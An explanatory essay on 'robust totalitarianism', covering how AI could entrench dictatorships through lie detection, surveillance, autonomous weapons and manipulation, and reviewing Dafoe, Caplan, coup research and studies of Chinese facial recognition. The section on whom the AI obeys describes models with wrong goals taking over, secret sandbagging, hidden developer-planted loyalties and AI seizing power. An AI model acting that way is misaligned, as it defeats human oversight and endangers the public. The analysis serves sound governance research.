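# Robust totalitarianism: how AI could make dictatorships last

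## The idea and its origin: Dafoe's warning and Caplan's argument

Robust totalitarianism is totalitarian rule that artificial intelligence (AI) makes very hard to remove. The term comes from Allan Dafoe, the founder of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). According to his GovAI profile, *Allan Dafoe*, he now directs work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. In *AI Governance*, a University of Oxford research agenda, Dafoe (2018) put robust totalitarianism first among four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning systems far more capable than those of 2018.

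Ten years earlier, the economist Bryan Caplan had asked whether totalitarian regimes fall because of their nature or because of luck. His answer, "The totalitarian threat", is a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan wrote mostly about brain science, genetics and world politics, and mentioned AI only in a footnote. But he explained how such regimes have ended and what might have saved them, which Dafoe's short entry does not cover.

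### Dafoe's definition

Dafoe names four technologies that could make totalitarian rule robust. Advanced lie detection would let officials find out what a person really thinks. Social manipulation would let them steer what people believe and whom they trust. Autonomous weapons can use force without a soldier behind each one. Physical sensors, once they are everywhere, would combine with the digital footprints people leave in searches, emails and phone locations to give the state a running record of each person's life.

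Dafoe argues that such tools could shift power from publics to elites, especially leaders. He applies the warning to existing dictatorships and also to democracies, which he says would become vulnerable to "totalitarian backsliding, capture, and consolidation". He does not define these terms, but they suggest a democracy decaying, a faction seizing control of one, and a ruler then making that control permanent. The other risks on his list are war between great powers, superhuman AI systems whose goals do not match human values, and a gradual loss of values as competition forces everyone to put power and wealth first.

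In his research agenda, Dafoe says that a focus on extreme risks need not imply that they are probable, and his central question is whether AI will make totalitarian systems "more capable and resilient". The worry still appears in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher 2025), an agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It lists four sources of catastrophe: loss of control over AI, misuse by malicious actors, great-power war and "authoritarian lock-in". Lock-in means an event after which some important feature of the future is very unlikely to change.

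Whether Dafoe took anything from Caplan is unclear. Dafoe never names Caplan in his agenda. He cites the 2008 book, but the citation is to Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter on AI, and he thanks Daniel Dewey for suggesting the statement of the four risks. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published since then by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, refers readers to both Dafoe and Caplan.

### Kinds of regime

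A totalitarian government tries to control all of life. Caplan takes his list of its features from the historian Richard Pipes: an official ideology that covers everything, a single party under a leader, police terror, party control of communications and the armed forces, and central command of the economy. He derives all of these from one aim, to remake human nature. People do not want to change that much, so the rulers must threaten them, and threats on that scale stay credible only if the rulers keep carrying them out. Control of the economy gives the party resources, removes rival centres of power and makes citizens depend on the state for a living. Caplan cites estimates that the Soviet regime killed about 20 million civilians, Nazi Germany 25 million and Maoist China 65 million.

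Authoritarianism is rule without real political competition that leaves much of private and economic life alone. Caplan's example is China after Mao, which moved from totalitarian to authoritarian rule but remained a dictatorship. He thinks authoritarianism is arguably still the most common form of government. Authoritarian governments also have a long record of lasting, so if one survives for decades with the help of AI, that proves little about totalitarian rule. Dafoe uses both terms, writing in one place of totalitarian systems and in another of surveillance that could reinforce authoritarian ones.

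A robust totalitarian regime is hard to remove but need not last forever, so the term could describe a single country for a few decades. Caplan's subject is stable totalitarianism, which lasts for many centuries or without end. Such a regime would have to survive every change of leader and every foreign rival for longer than almost any government in history.

### Why the twentieth-century regimes ended

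Caplan thinks the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last. Hitler's fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its people after Stalin died, and China began to let its citizens live fairly normal lives after Mao died in 1976. Caplan asks whether this short duration was "inherent or accidental". If it was inherent, the danger is self-limiting and hardly counts as a global catastrophic risk. If it was accidental, later rulers could study the mistakes and avoid them. He concedes that there are very few cases, and that the collapse of the Soviet bloc was so interconnected that it counts as one observation. Still, he thinks most of the evidence suggests the short duration was accidental.

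Germany is Caplan's clearest case. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and only foreign armies removed him. His generals wanted a less aggressive policy, so pressure from below did not push him into the war. Caplan argues that Hitler would probably have stayed dictator for life if he had been more cautious abroad. This claim is weaker than it looks, because conquest was central to Nazi ideology and a cautious Hitler would have led a rather different movement. Caplan also gives some evidence against his own argument. Stalin ignored overwhelming signs that Germany was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan blames these mistakes on the concentration of power in one person and on what can be called the information problem, in which a dictator remains ignorant of the truth because people are afraid to report bad news. Both causes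 are features of the system, so at least part of its fragility came from within.

Stalin and Mao avoided Hitler's fate and ruled until they died. Their regimes then faced the succession problem, the chance that a dictator's successors will not want to continue the regime as it was. Nikita Khrushchev kept the basic structure of Stalin's state but killed far fewer people, released most of the slave labourers, took many of Stalin's victims back into the party and let Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish some of his work. Many communists at home and abroad lost heart when they heard from their own party that Stalin had been a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev stopped public talk of the party's past but did not bring back mass murder. As the leadership aged, reliable veterans of the Stalin years became hard to find, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, then 54, became General Secretary. His moderate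 reforms led to larger changes. The satellite states of Eastern Europe broke away in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

China changed faster. Deng Xiaoping came to power after a brief struggle. He reduced the role of Maoist ideology in daily life, effectively privatised farming and gradually moved towards markets.

Caplan argues that totalitarianism ended in the Soviet Union and China because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain it. He rejects the common explanation that these systems had simply stopped working, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. He adds that the old leaders could have tried much harder to keep reformers from succeeding them. The Soviet leadership could have considered only hard-liners in 1985, and Mao could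 have executed everyone he suspected of capitalist sympathies, including Deng.

That last claim depends on the rulers knowing who the doubters are. Caplan himself says that Khrushchev's turn against Stalin was perhaps unforeseeable and that Gorbachev's full intentions are still unclear. A party cannot select for loyalty it cannot observe, and ambitious people in a police state have good reason to hide their doubts.

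### The hermit's dilemma

Caplan argues that successors lost faith mainly because neighboring countries were freer, and people there were plainly richer and happier. The regimes limited contact with foreigners, but news still got in, and senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves.

A regime can respond by isolating itself, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. For a few generations, this would limit future leaders' exposure to foreign ideas. But totalitarian economies have trouble growing and learning even with access to other countries' inventions. Without that access, progress becomes very slow, and the state may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove its government at little risk to themselves. Totalitarian states must therefore choose between staying open, which risks the loyalty of their elite, and closing, which risks defeat in war.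 Authoritarian states face only a mild form of this dilemma. Many give their citizens a reasonable standard of living, so seeing life abroad does less damage to loyalty, and the state can trade with other countries and learn from them more safely.

The dilemma disappears if there is no free world left. Under a single totalitarian world government, officials would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible. The state could stop advancing without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even help it, since a ban on all change is easier to apply than a ban on dangerous change. Caplan thinks a world of a few totalitarian powers, like the three in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be more stable than the twentieth century was, because each would need to keep pace only with other stagnant societies. The danger to them would be secession, since any new country might liberalise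 and make the rest look bad.

### Which technologies Caplan feared

Caplan previewed the chapter on the economics site Econlib in 2005. He argued that the technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and that the political danger is movement towards world government.

Caplan does not expect better surveillance to make totalitarianism last longer, so it is not his main concern, though it is what most people fear from a high-tech dictatorship. He grants that the telescreen of *1984*, a television that watches its viewers, would make dissent easier to root out. But these regimes were already secure enough against ordinary dissent, which never brought them down while their leaders remained committed. After Stalin, the Soviet state kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year.

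The people who could end totalitarian rule were sceptics inside the party, and Caplan looks for inventions a regime could use against them. Brain scans might expose officials who hide their doubts. New psychiatric drugs might make people docile without making them noticeably less productive. Political outlook is partly heritable, so a regime could use genetic tests to keep people disposed to critical thinking out of the party, or even breed loyal citizens in state institutions. Life extension would instead keep the same leader in place, so that succession rarely became an issue. Caplan thinks Stalin and Mao might still be in power if they had had the means to stay in peak condition.

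Dafoe's four technologies differ in importance when judged against this list. Lie detection serves the same purpose as Caplan's brain scan and directly addresses the succession problem. Sensors and digital footprints look more like the telescreen, unless a ruler uses them to monitor his own officials and can infer from their behaviour what they are hiding. Autonomous weapons affect a check that Caplan hardly considers, which is a ruler's need for soldiers willing to carry out repression.

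Caplan admits that technology has also worked against totalitarian regimes. Photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise. But he argues that the effects of past inventions are a poor guide to those of future ones, and he expects technology to eventually supply what a stable totalitarian regime needs. He also allows that such a regime might be less violent than those of the past, since it would need little terror to control a population that drugs or genes had made obedient, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

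### The probabilities

Caplan estimates probabilities, though he admits that they involve guesswork. His estimates are only for the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges within the next thousand years and then lasts for a thousand years or more.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (everything he knows) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with reproductive choices left to parents | 3% |
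| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall in the next thousand years | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures imply something about world government that he does not spell out. Let w be the probability that the number of countries falls to one, and q the probability of the event if it does not. Then:

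0.05 = 0.25w + q(1 − w)

Since q cannot be negative, w can be at most 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%. If q is 1%, w is about 17%. Caplan's 5% estimate therefore implies at most a 20% chance that the world unites under one state in the next millennium.

Political unity also affects Caplan's estimate far more than technology does. He puts the risk at 0.1% if the number of countries does not decline and 25% if there is only one, a 250-fold increase. The risk is only a little over three times higher if governments rather than parents control genetic screening. Some of the gap between these effects follows from how he defines the event, because a totalitarian world government requires a world government. (Read literally, the 0.1% should be zero, but it may allow for countries that keep their names and lose their independence.) The 25% is more informative, because it means Caplan thinks the odds are three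 to one against thousand-year totalitarian rule even in a united world. None of his numbers measures the risk Dafoe described, which could occur in a single country.

In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan repeated his estimate of 5% over a thousand years and said the scenario was worth thinking about, but that he had never lost a night's sleep over it. If the risk were spread evenly, it would be about half a percent per century, and he expects world government to arrive slowly if at all.

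### World government as cure and cause

Nick Bostrom, one of the book's editors, disagreed with Caplan in correspondence. Bostrom had introduced the idea of a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines as a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The agency need not be a tyrant, so Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present division into states does.

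Caplan replies in a footnote that any world government will begin democratically, but that this gives little assurance that it will stay democratic. Once it exists, there is at least a modest chance that it will turn totalitarian, with no outside world left to act as a safety valve. Bostrom had also described a route that skips democracy, in which one country or bloc achieves a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI and uses it to subjugate the rest. Caplan finds this highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough before its owner could exploit it.

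This second reply matters most for AI, but Caplan gives it only one sentence, and it rests on a guess about how fast rivals can catch up. Dafoe leaves the question open. He lists a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow world domination, among the things researchers should study, and thinks it more likely where technology favours the attacker or whoever moves first. If such a lead could last, the world could be united without the centuries of peaceful merger that Caplan had in mind when he pointed to the European Union.

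Caplan expects fear to drive the merger. Climate change, terrorism and epidemics all seem too big for any one country to handle, which gives people a reason to build stronger global institutions. Totalitarian rule has also usually come from movements that see a grave danger and demand great sacrifices. He therefore warns that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could be used to justify a world government, which could then decay into something worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. He grants that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity really is doomed without decisive action. But he thinks the twentieth century shows that this is seldom the case, and that "moderation and inaction are underrated".

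Dafoe's agenda shows how hard the warning is to follow for someone who also takes the other risks of AI seriously. He writes that safety from dangerous AI may require centralised control over its development, or extensive surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. But he also names totalitarian capture as one of the two main ways such institutions could go wrong. To protect against it, he points to safeguards that countries already use, including free elections, independent courts, federalism and the division of power.

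## How AI could remove the checks on a dictator

Lie detection, manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors make a regime robust only if they remove something that would otherwise have brought it down. Dafoe and several later writers each supply part of an argument that AI would do this. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Dictators fall largely because they depend on people who can refuse to serve them: soldiers, police, officials, workers and successors.
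2. AI can do these people's work.
3. The AI will obey the ruler.
4. Citizens and rivals will not gain as much from AI as the ruler does.

If all four hold, AI makes dictatorships last longer. A simple case helps show where each could fail. Protesters have filled the main square of a capital, and the ruler orders his forces to fire on them.

### Dependence on people who can refuse

In an ordinary army, an order to shoot protesters goes from the ruler to a minister, then to a general, a local commander, the officers at the square and finally the soldiers. The minister can stall or warn the protesters. The general can ask for the order in writing or change sides. An officer can report that the roads are blocked, and a soldier can aim over people's heads. Suppose the order must pass through five people, each with a 95% chance of complying. If they decide independently, it gets through about 77%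 of the time (0.95⁵). In reality, people watch each other, so one refusal makes the next more likely.

Dafoe says one historical check on leaders was their need for the consent of officers and soldiers. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the AI developer Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, says that people who grabbed power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to implement policies and citizens to comply, and that enough refusals could stop them.

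A dictator's need for people willing to shoot protesters often fails to check his power. In January 2026, Iranians in all 31 provinces joined the country's largest protests since 1979. According to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026), the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign Shia militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. The paper cites the case as evidence that surveillance technology did not save the regime, but it also shows that a ruler can find enough people willing to shoot. Still, the use of foreigners is consistent with the idea that troops may refuse to fire on their own people, since foreigners are less likely than local conscripts to have friends or relatives in the crowd.

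Caplan argues that totalitarian rule ended only when people at the top came to doubt it. If he is right, Stalin's soldiers would have fired on the crowd anyway, and replacing them with machines would have changed little. The regime's survival depended on whether his successors would still give the order. The premise that AI could remove the checks on a dictator covers successors too, but drones would not keep them loyal to his aims. For that, a ruler would need AI that exposes their doubts or carries on his aims after his death.

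An estimate by Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the long-term future, seems to count against Caplan's emphasis on succession. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on whether AI could make institutions last for millions of years, reports his finding that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Most dictators seem to lose power for other reasons before old age would end their rule. Sandberg had not yet published the full results.

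However, how long one person rules is a different question from how long an ideology lasts. When one general overthrows another, the dictator's tenure ends, but the system may stay the same. The Soviet system survived Khrushchev's removal, and Deng changed China's course without ending the party's rule. Sandberg's average also covers dictators of every kind, many of them far less secure than Stalin or Mao. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, so longer lives could have extended their rule by much more than four years.

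Sandberg's four-year estimate also reflects a world in which dictators face many other dangers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each year a dictator has a 1 in 12 chance of being overthrown and a 1 in 24 chance of losing power through old age. The combined risk is about 1 in 8, so he rules for about eight years on average. Without ageing he would rule for 12, which matches the estimated gain of four years. Now suppose AI cuts the yearly risk of overthrow to 1 in 120. He rules for about 20 years if he ages and 120 if he does not, so ending ageing adds a century. If AI protected dictators from their subordinates, ageing and succession would therefore matter far more than they do for the average dictator today.

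### Machines in place of soldiers and workers

Dafoe lists six factors that seem especially important to how liberal and democratic a government is: control over wealth, surveillance, repression, persuasion, personal advisers and tools for collective action. He expects AI to increase inequality and to enable any state that wants to monitor and disrupt groups working against it to do so. Personal advisers and tools for collective action could strengthen citizens instead.

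Autonomous weapons bear most directly on the order to fire, because they could let a dictator repress people without the consent of officers or soldiers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a single leader could in theory control an army of 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million-drone army* (2026). In the square, the change would look roughly like this:

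| Step | Who could refuse in a human chain | Who could refuse in an automated chain |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the attack | Ministers and generals, who can object, stall or leak the plan | Possibly no one, if an AI system draws up the plan |
| Passing on the order | Commanders and officers | The engineers who run the network |
| Firing | Every soldier at the square | The AI itself, if its developers built it to refuse |
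| Keeping the force running | Drivers, armourers and cooks | Technicians who repair, charge and update the drones |

An automated crackdown still involves people, but fewer of them, and they are further from where force is used. A technician in a depot may not know what the drones will do that afternoon.

A ruler also wouldn't have to replace the whole army. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. A modest number of obedient machines might likewise deter wavering human units from joining the crowd. So a ruler could stop depending on soldiers long before AI can do every job. Forecasts of complete automation vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, but the same chance that all occupations would be automated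 only by 2116.

Workers can refuse too, by going on strike. 80,000 Hours argues that governments have a selfish reason to look after their people, because happier and healthier citizens work better, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. If AI companies supplied the vast majority of state revenue, that reason would largely disappear. A general strike in support of the protesters would then do the ruler little harm.

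Replacing workers would take much more automation than replacing soldiers, since machines would have to run farms, ports and power stations. A government's dependence on workers is also probably a more important check in democracies and milder dictatorships than in totalitarian states. Stalin and Mao starved millions of people whose labour they needed, so economic dependence gave those people little protection.

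### Whom the AI obeys

Researchers have not solved the alignment problem, the task of making AI do what people intend. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that humanity knows less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling human beings, but still expects that AI could eventually serve a dictator more reliably than people do. Developers could test it in many simulated emergencies, perhaps read its thoughts directly, and build it without the desire for status that makes generals dangerous.

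If the people building AI fail to give it the goals they intend but keep building more capable systems anyway, *AGI and Lock-in* predicts that AI systems with the wrong goals will end up ruling the world. The dictator would lose power, but nobody would be freed. In a smaller failure, a model might secretly do worse work on tasks that conflict with values it picked up in training. A ruler would not want drones with this flaw, but protesters could hardly count on it to protect them.

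Even a perfectly obedient AI system has to obey someone, and that person could misuse it. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, is mainly about the risk of a small group seizing power, including in an established democracy. It describes three ways AI could help. Leaders could replace staff with AI loyal only to them. Developers could give AI a secret loyalty that security tests miss and that appears only after deployment. Or a few officials could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons. 80,000 Hours adds that an attacker with a strong lead in hacking could take over many military systems at once.

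AI could make dictatorship more durable while making individual dictators less secure. Secret loyalties and hacking threaten dictators as well as democracies. A ruler who replaces thousands of officers with a drone network run by ten engineers has fewer people to fear, but one of those engineers might be able to stage a coup that once would have taken a large conspiracy. Such a coup would remove the ruler but not necessarily end the dictatorship, because the new ruler would inherit the drones.

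Davidson and his co-authors propose that AI projects set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their best models with several parties. They also propose that governments oversee these projects and buy AI for critical uses from more than one independent supplier, and that AI used by the state obey the law rather than one person. A drone network built this way would refuse an unlawful order to fire on the square, even if it came from the head of state. If the drones' AI came from more than one supplier, no single company could turn the whole force against the government.

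In Claude's constitution, Anthropic similarly asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that power grabs have needed, and to refuse to help with them, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic itself makes the request. The company also warns that laws could change in ways that help people concentrate power. This addresses a weakness of AI that simply obeys the law, since a dictator can rewrite the law.

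Such safeguards have to be in place before a ruler gains full control. An established dictator can order a system without them, or retrain a model that its developer has released for anyone to download. It is therefore more plausible that AI will obey the ruler in a dictatorship with its own AI industry than in a democracy whose courts and legislature still control what the army buys. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, argues that a misaligned system could easily take power for itself, because would-be dictators would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

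### What citizens and rivals gain

Dafoe suggests several ways in which AI could work against concentrated power. Personal AI advisers could help citizens take part in politics with better information and less effort, though he thinks advisers this capable may not arrive until we are close to AGI (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person). Other tools could help people act together, for example by letting an American promise to vote for a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate agreed to do the same. Such promises could also help people organize large protests, since many will protest only if enough others do.

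He also describes surveillance that protects privacy. Cryptographic methods let a computer analyse data without decrypting it, so police could search for evidence of a crime without being able to read everyone's messages. This might reduce the conflict between security and privacy.

Dafoe's counterweights might help prevent a democracy from becoming a dictatorship, but they are much less useful to people who already live under one. A state that controls communications can block an app for organising protests, or run the app itself and arrest everyone who signs up. Privacy-preserving surveillance limits a government only if someone can force it to use the technology.

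The political scientists Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, who study Chinese censorship, are less sure that AI will favour rulers. In Rory Truex's interview *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), Pan argues that no new technology favours governments or citizens from the start. Social media did not lead to democratisation, though people called it a liberation technology during the Arab Spring. Roberts expects a "cat and mouse game" in which people learn how the state uses AI and change their behaviour. However, she thinks AI currently makes censorship easier, because a few companies supply the best models. China can block ChatGPT and leave most people with domestic models that the state controls.

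Foreign rivals will also have AI. A dictatorship that fell behind them could lose a war, as Nazi Germany did, even if its soldiers or drones were obedient. The idea that AI could remove the checks on a dictator is therefore most plausible where the ruler can both restrict AI at home and keep up with other countries.

Anastasopoulos and Lian offer a mathematical reason to doubt that surveillance will give rulers complete control. Suppose a system that is 99% accurate scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats. It catches nearly all ten, but it also flags about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged is a threat. The police waste resources and anger the public if they pursue everyone flagged, but they miss more real threats if they make the system less sensitive. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can shift this trade-off but not eliminate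 it.

Their argument identifies a real problem but exaggerates how permanent it is. If the tests' errors were independent, a second test with the same accuracy would cut the number of innocent suspects to about 100, and a third would cut it to about one. AI could make these extra tests cheap. But their errors may not be independent, because tests that learn from the same data are likely to make the same mistakes. Some rulers also care little about false alarms. Stalin, for example, stayed in power until he died, even though his police arrested enormous numbers of innocent people.

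China's pandemic controls provoked a public backlash, but it did not bring down the government. Apps gave each person a colour-coded health status that could determine whether they were allowed to travel. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anger at lockdowns grew into protests in several cities that November, and on December 7 the government announced a sweeping relaxation of the rules. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters.

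### The information problem

Even with obedient forces, a ruler who doesn't know what is happening can make disastrous mistakes. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn this weakness into a strength. Twentieth-century dictatorships tried to concentrate information in one place but could not make good use of it, whereas machine learning could use such data to understand and manipulate people.

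*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued the opposite, that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing the regime's own fantasies. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) explains why. When officials' careers depend on a statistic, they falsify it, and a model trained on false data gives false answers. Democracies also have trouble with biased data, but they have more critics who are free to point out the errors. Farrell admits that the claims in *Spirals of Delusion* were plausible but not proven.

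He considers a study by the political scientist Eddie Yang stronger evidence. A regime wants both to silence its critics and to know what people think, but frightened people hide their opinions. Yang tested whether AI could overcome this conflict by scoring 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company used to detect politically sensitive content. He found that self-censorship had left too few examples of what people might say if they stopped being afraid. A ruler would need the system most when facing a crowd, but the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), adds that accuracy fell further during crises, when people reveal their true preferences.

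More censored data barely improved the model, but posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China does not censor, improved it considerably. Free countries may therefore supply information that helps dictatorships control their own people. A totalitarian world government would lose its best source of uncensored speech, which complicates Caplan's argument that such a government would be stable.

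In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang argues that better algorithms, more computing power and more data will not solve the problem. That may be too pessimistic from a ruler's point of view, since Yang's own result shows that the right outside data helps, and many current language models have learned from text written all over the world. But a ruler still cannot learn from foreign text what his own citizens currently think.

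AI may help more with facts that people cannot easily hide. A government could use satellites and sensors to measure a harvest instead of asking the local party secretary, and Roberts suggests that automated surveillance could make it rely less on officials who have their own interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that officials will learn to manipulate the new systems, for example by suppressing alerts when their superiors demand stability. Their objection is strongest where officials still enter the data or choose the settings.

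*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper published by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models a dictator who becomes trapped by his own repression. Repression reduces the immediate threat to him but makes losing power more dangerous, so he starts to value loyalty over competence in his advisers. Less competent advisers make bad decisions more likely, and bad decisions and repression reinforce each other. An AI adviser that was both loyal and competent could break this cycle. But this would work only if the ruler tolerated being contradicted, and he could have the AI retrained whenever he disliked its answers.

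Bad information does not always shorten a dictatorship. Mao's policies caused mass starvation, yet he kept power until he died. If AI makes the information problem worse, it may lead to more wars and famines without bringing down the government responsible for them.

An automated army could add to the ruler's ignorance. When officers hesitate to fire on a crowd, he learns how much support he has lost, and he may still have time to make concessions. He would get no such warning from drones that always obey, so he would have to judge the public mood from surveillance of people who are afraid to show what they think.

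## What studies of AI surveillance, censorship and persuasion have found

AI might help a dictatorship by reducing protest, by preventing insiders from defecting, or by making the regime last longer. Researchers know most about protest, because they can count demonstrations. Officials who are thinking of betraying a ruler hide it, and regimes collapse too rarely for good statistics. But protest matters least on Caplan's view, because he argued that ordinary dissent never brought down a totalitarian regime whose leaders were still committed to it.

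### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most thorough study of protest is *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). The economists collected records of 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database that extracts events from news reports. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies, and found about 28,000 with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

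Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area. This makes it hard to measure whether the technology reduces protest, because the places that bought the most may also have the most protest, even if they would have had more without it.

Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. When people are protesting in several parts of China, two equally discontented cities may have different turnouts because their weather differs that day, which has nothing to do with the police. The researchers could then check whether weather made less difference where police had already bought a lot of AI. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of protest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, so the researchers did not have to guess which weather encourages it (a storm may keep people at home, but storm damage may also anger them).

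The table gives the results for an increase of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the amounts bought typically vary.

| What the local government had bought | Change in the effect of protest-friendly weather |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition for the police | Down by about a quarter |
| Facial recognition and high-resolution cameras for the police | Down by about half |
| Cameras for the police, considered alone | No clear reduction |
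| Facial recognition for other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | No clear reduction |

The last row is a placebo test. AI in hospitals and schools was not associated with less protest. It should have been if places that buy a lot of AI have less protest simply because they are richer or better run. The result for cameras suggests that, to reduce protest, police must be able to identify the people in a crowd as well as film them.

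The main estimate is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the analysis, it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, rather than the usual 5%. It also measures how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the total amount of unrest. In average weather, an extra standard deviation of police AI was associated with almost no change in unrest, so the "quarter" can't be read as a 25% fall in protest. That comparison may hide a real reduction in unrest, since police buy AI where they expect trouble.

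Police departments that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is some evidence that AI can do the work of people who might refuse an order. The evidence is limited because a desk officer can still ignore an alert or warn a friend, and the study did not measure loyalty.

The same study also examined companies that won politically motivated contracts, defined as those a security agency signed after a quarter of above-average unrest in its area. Within two years of winning their first such contract, firms produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6%, and became about three times as likely to start exporting. The export figure is less certain because exports were rare, with only 176 deals among 7,837 firms. Much of the new software was for commercial customers. A contract can give a firm money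 and access to government data, both of which it can use to develop other products.

Beraja and colleagues describe a cycle in which the regime buys AI to control people, the purchases strengthen the industry, and the industry supplies better tools of control. This bears on Caplan's claim that totalitarian states must choose between isolation and staying competitive, because here repression helped an advanced industry grow. But these firms also had private customers and could sell abroad, so a state that ran the whole economy and cut itself off from other countries would lose much of that benefit.

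The economists say in a footnote that they do not think China's political stability comes mainly from AI, or that its AI industry owes its success mainly to repression. Less protest in a city also does not mean that the national regime will last longer. The Communist Party stayed in power throughout the period, both where police had a lot of AI and where they had little, so the data cannot show whether AI prolonged its rule.

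### Digital repression and the survival of regimes

Researchers have to compare many countries to study how long dictatorships survive. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) used experts' ratings of how far governments censor, monitor and shut down social media, filter and shut down the internet, and replace foreign platforms with ones they control. Much of this requires no AI, so the study tests digital control in general.

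Protest is a greater danger to modern dictatorships than Caplan's examples suggest. Frantz and colleagues report that coups removed about a third of the dictatorships that fell between 1946 and 2000, while protests removed 16%. Among those that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups removed about 9% and protests 23%. Most of these governments were authoritarian rather than totalitarian, so the figures don't refute Caplan. But they do mean that a tool for suppressing protest could keep many authoritarian rulers in power.

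Digital repression does seem to suppress protest. When a dictatorship's score for digital repression rose by one unit, a fairly large increase, the chance of any protest in the following year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from a baseline of 58%. In Cambodia, anti-government protests fell from 36 in 2014 to one in 2017 after the government blocked Facebook for a time, closed internet cafes in one province and set up a "Cyber War Team" to monitor the internet. The government also used brute force against protesters, so the decline cannot be attributed to digital repression alone.

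The evidence that digital repression helps regimes survive is much weaker. Frantz and colleagues compared regimes and found that those with one more unit of digital repression had a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower than the 3.7% baseline. If these risks stayed constant, the average regime would last about 42 years instead of 27. But the result was not statistically significant when the researchers used other standard methods. Regimes that censor heavily may also have other strengths that keep them in power.

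In a better test, Frantz and colleagues looked at whether the same regime became safer when it increased digital repression, and found an effect close to zero. But only 41 regimes collapsed from 2001 to 2017, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit.

In an essay quoted by Democracy Digest, the three researchers wrote that the typical dictatorship ruled for about ten years between 1946 and 2000, but for nearly 25 years since then, as digital tools spread. The timing suggests that these tools help dictatorships last, but it is weak evidence. China's and Cuba's regimes, for example, had each ruled for decades before the internet reached them.

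When governments used more digital repression, they also tortured and killed more of their opponents, perhaps because they could find them more easily. Egypt's government reportedly installed software on dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their movements, which helped it arrest at least 33 opposition figures. Evidence from the digital tools of the last two decades therefore does not support Caplan's idea that a future totalitarian state might need little terror.

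Defections by insiders remain almost unstudied. Frantz and colleagues note that the Chinese government often leaves posts about local corruption online to monitor its own officials. The literature review *How Authoritarianism Transforms* cites a study by Xu Xu that found digital surveillance leads to more targeted repression and makes it cheaper for a dictator to buy people's support. These findings suggest surveillance could help a ruler manage his subordinates, but they don't show whether it stops a general from joining a plot or a future leader from hiding his doubts. Coups have become rarer as surveillance has spread, but these studies didn't test whether one caused the other.

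### Tunisia's fall

Tunisia's government fell in 2011 even though its average digital repression score was the third highest among the dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues studied, behind only North Korea and Turkmenistan. Its president, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, had ruled since 1987.

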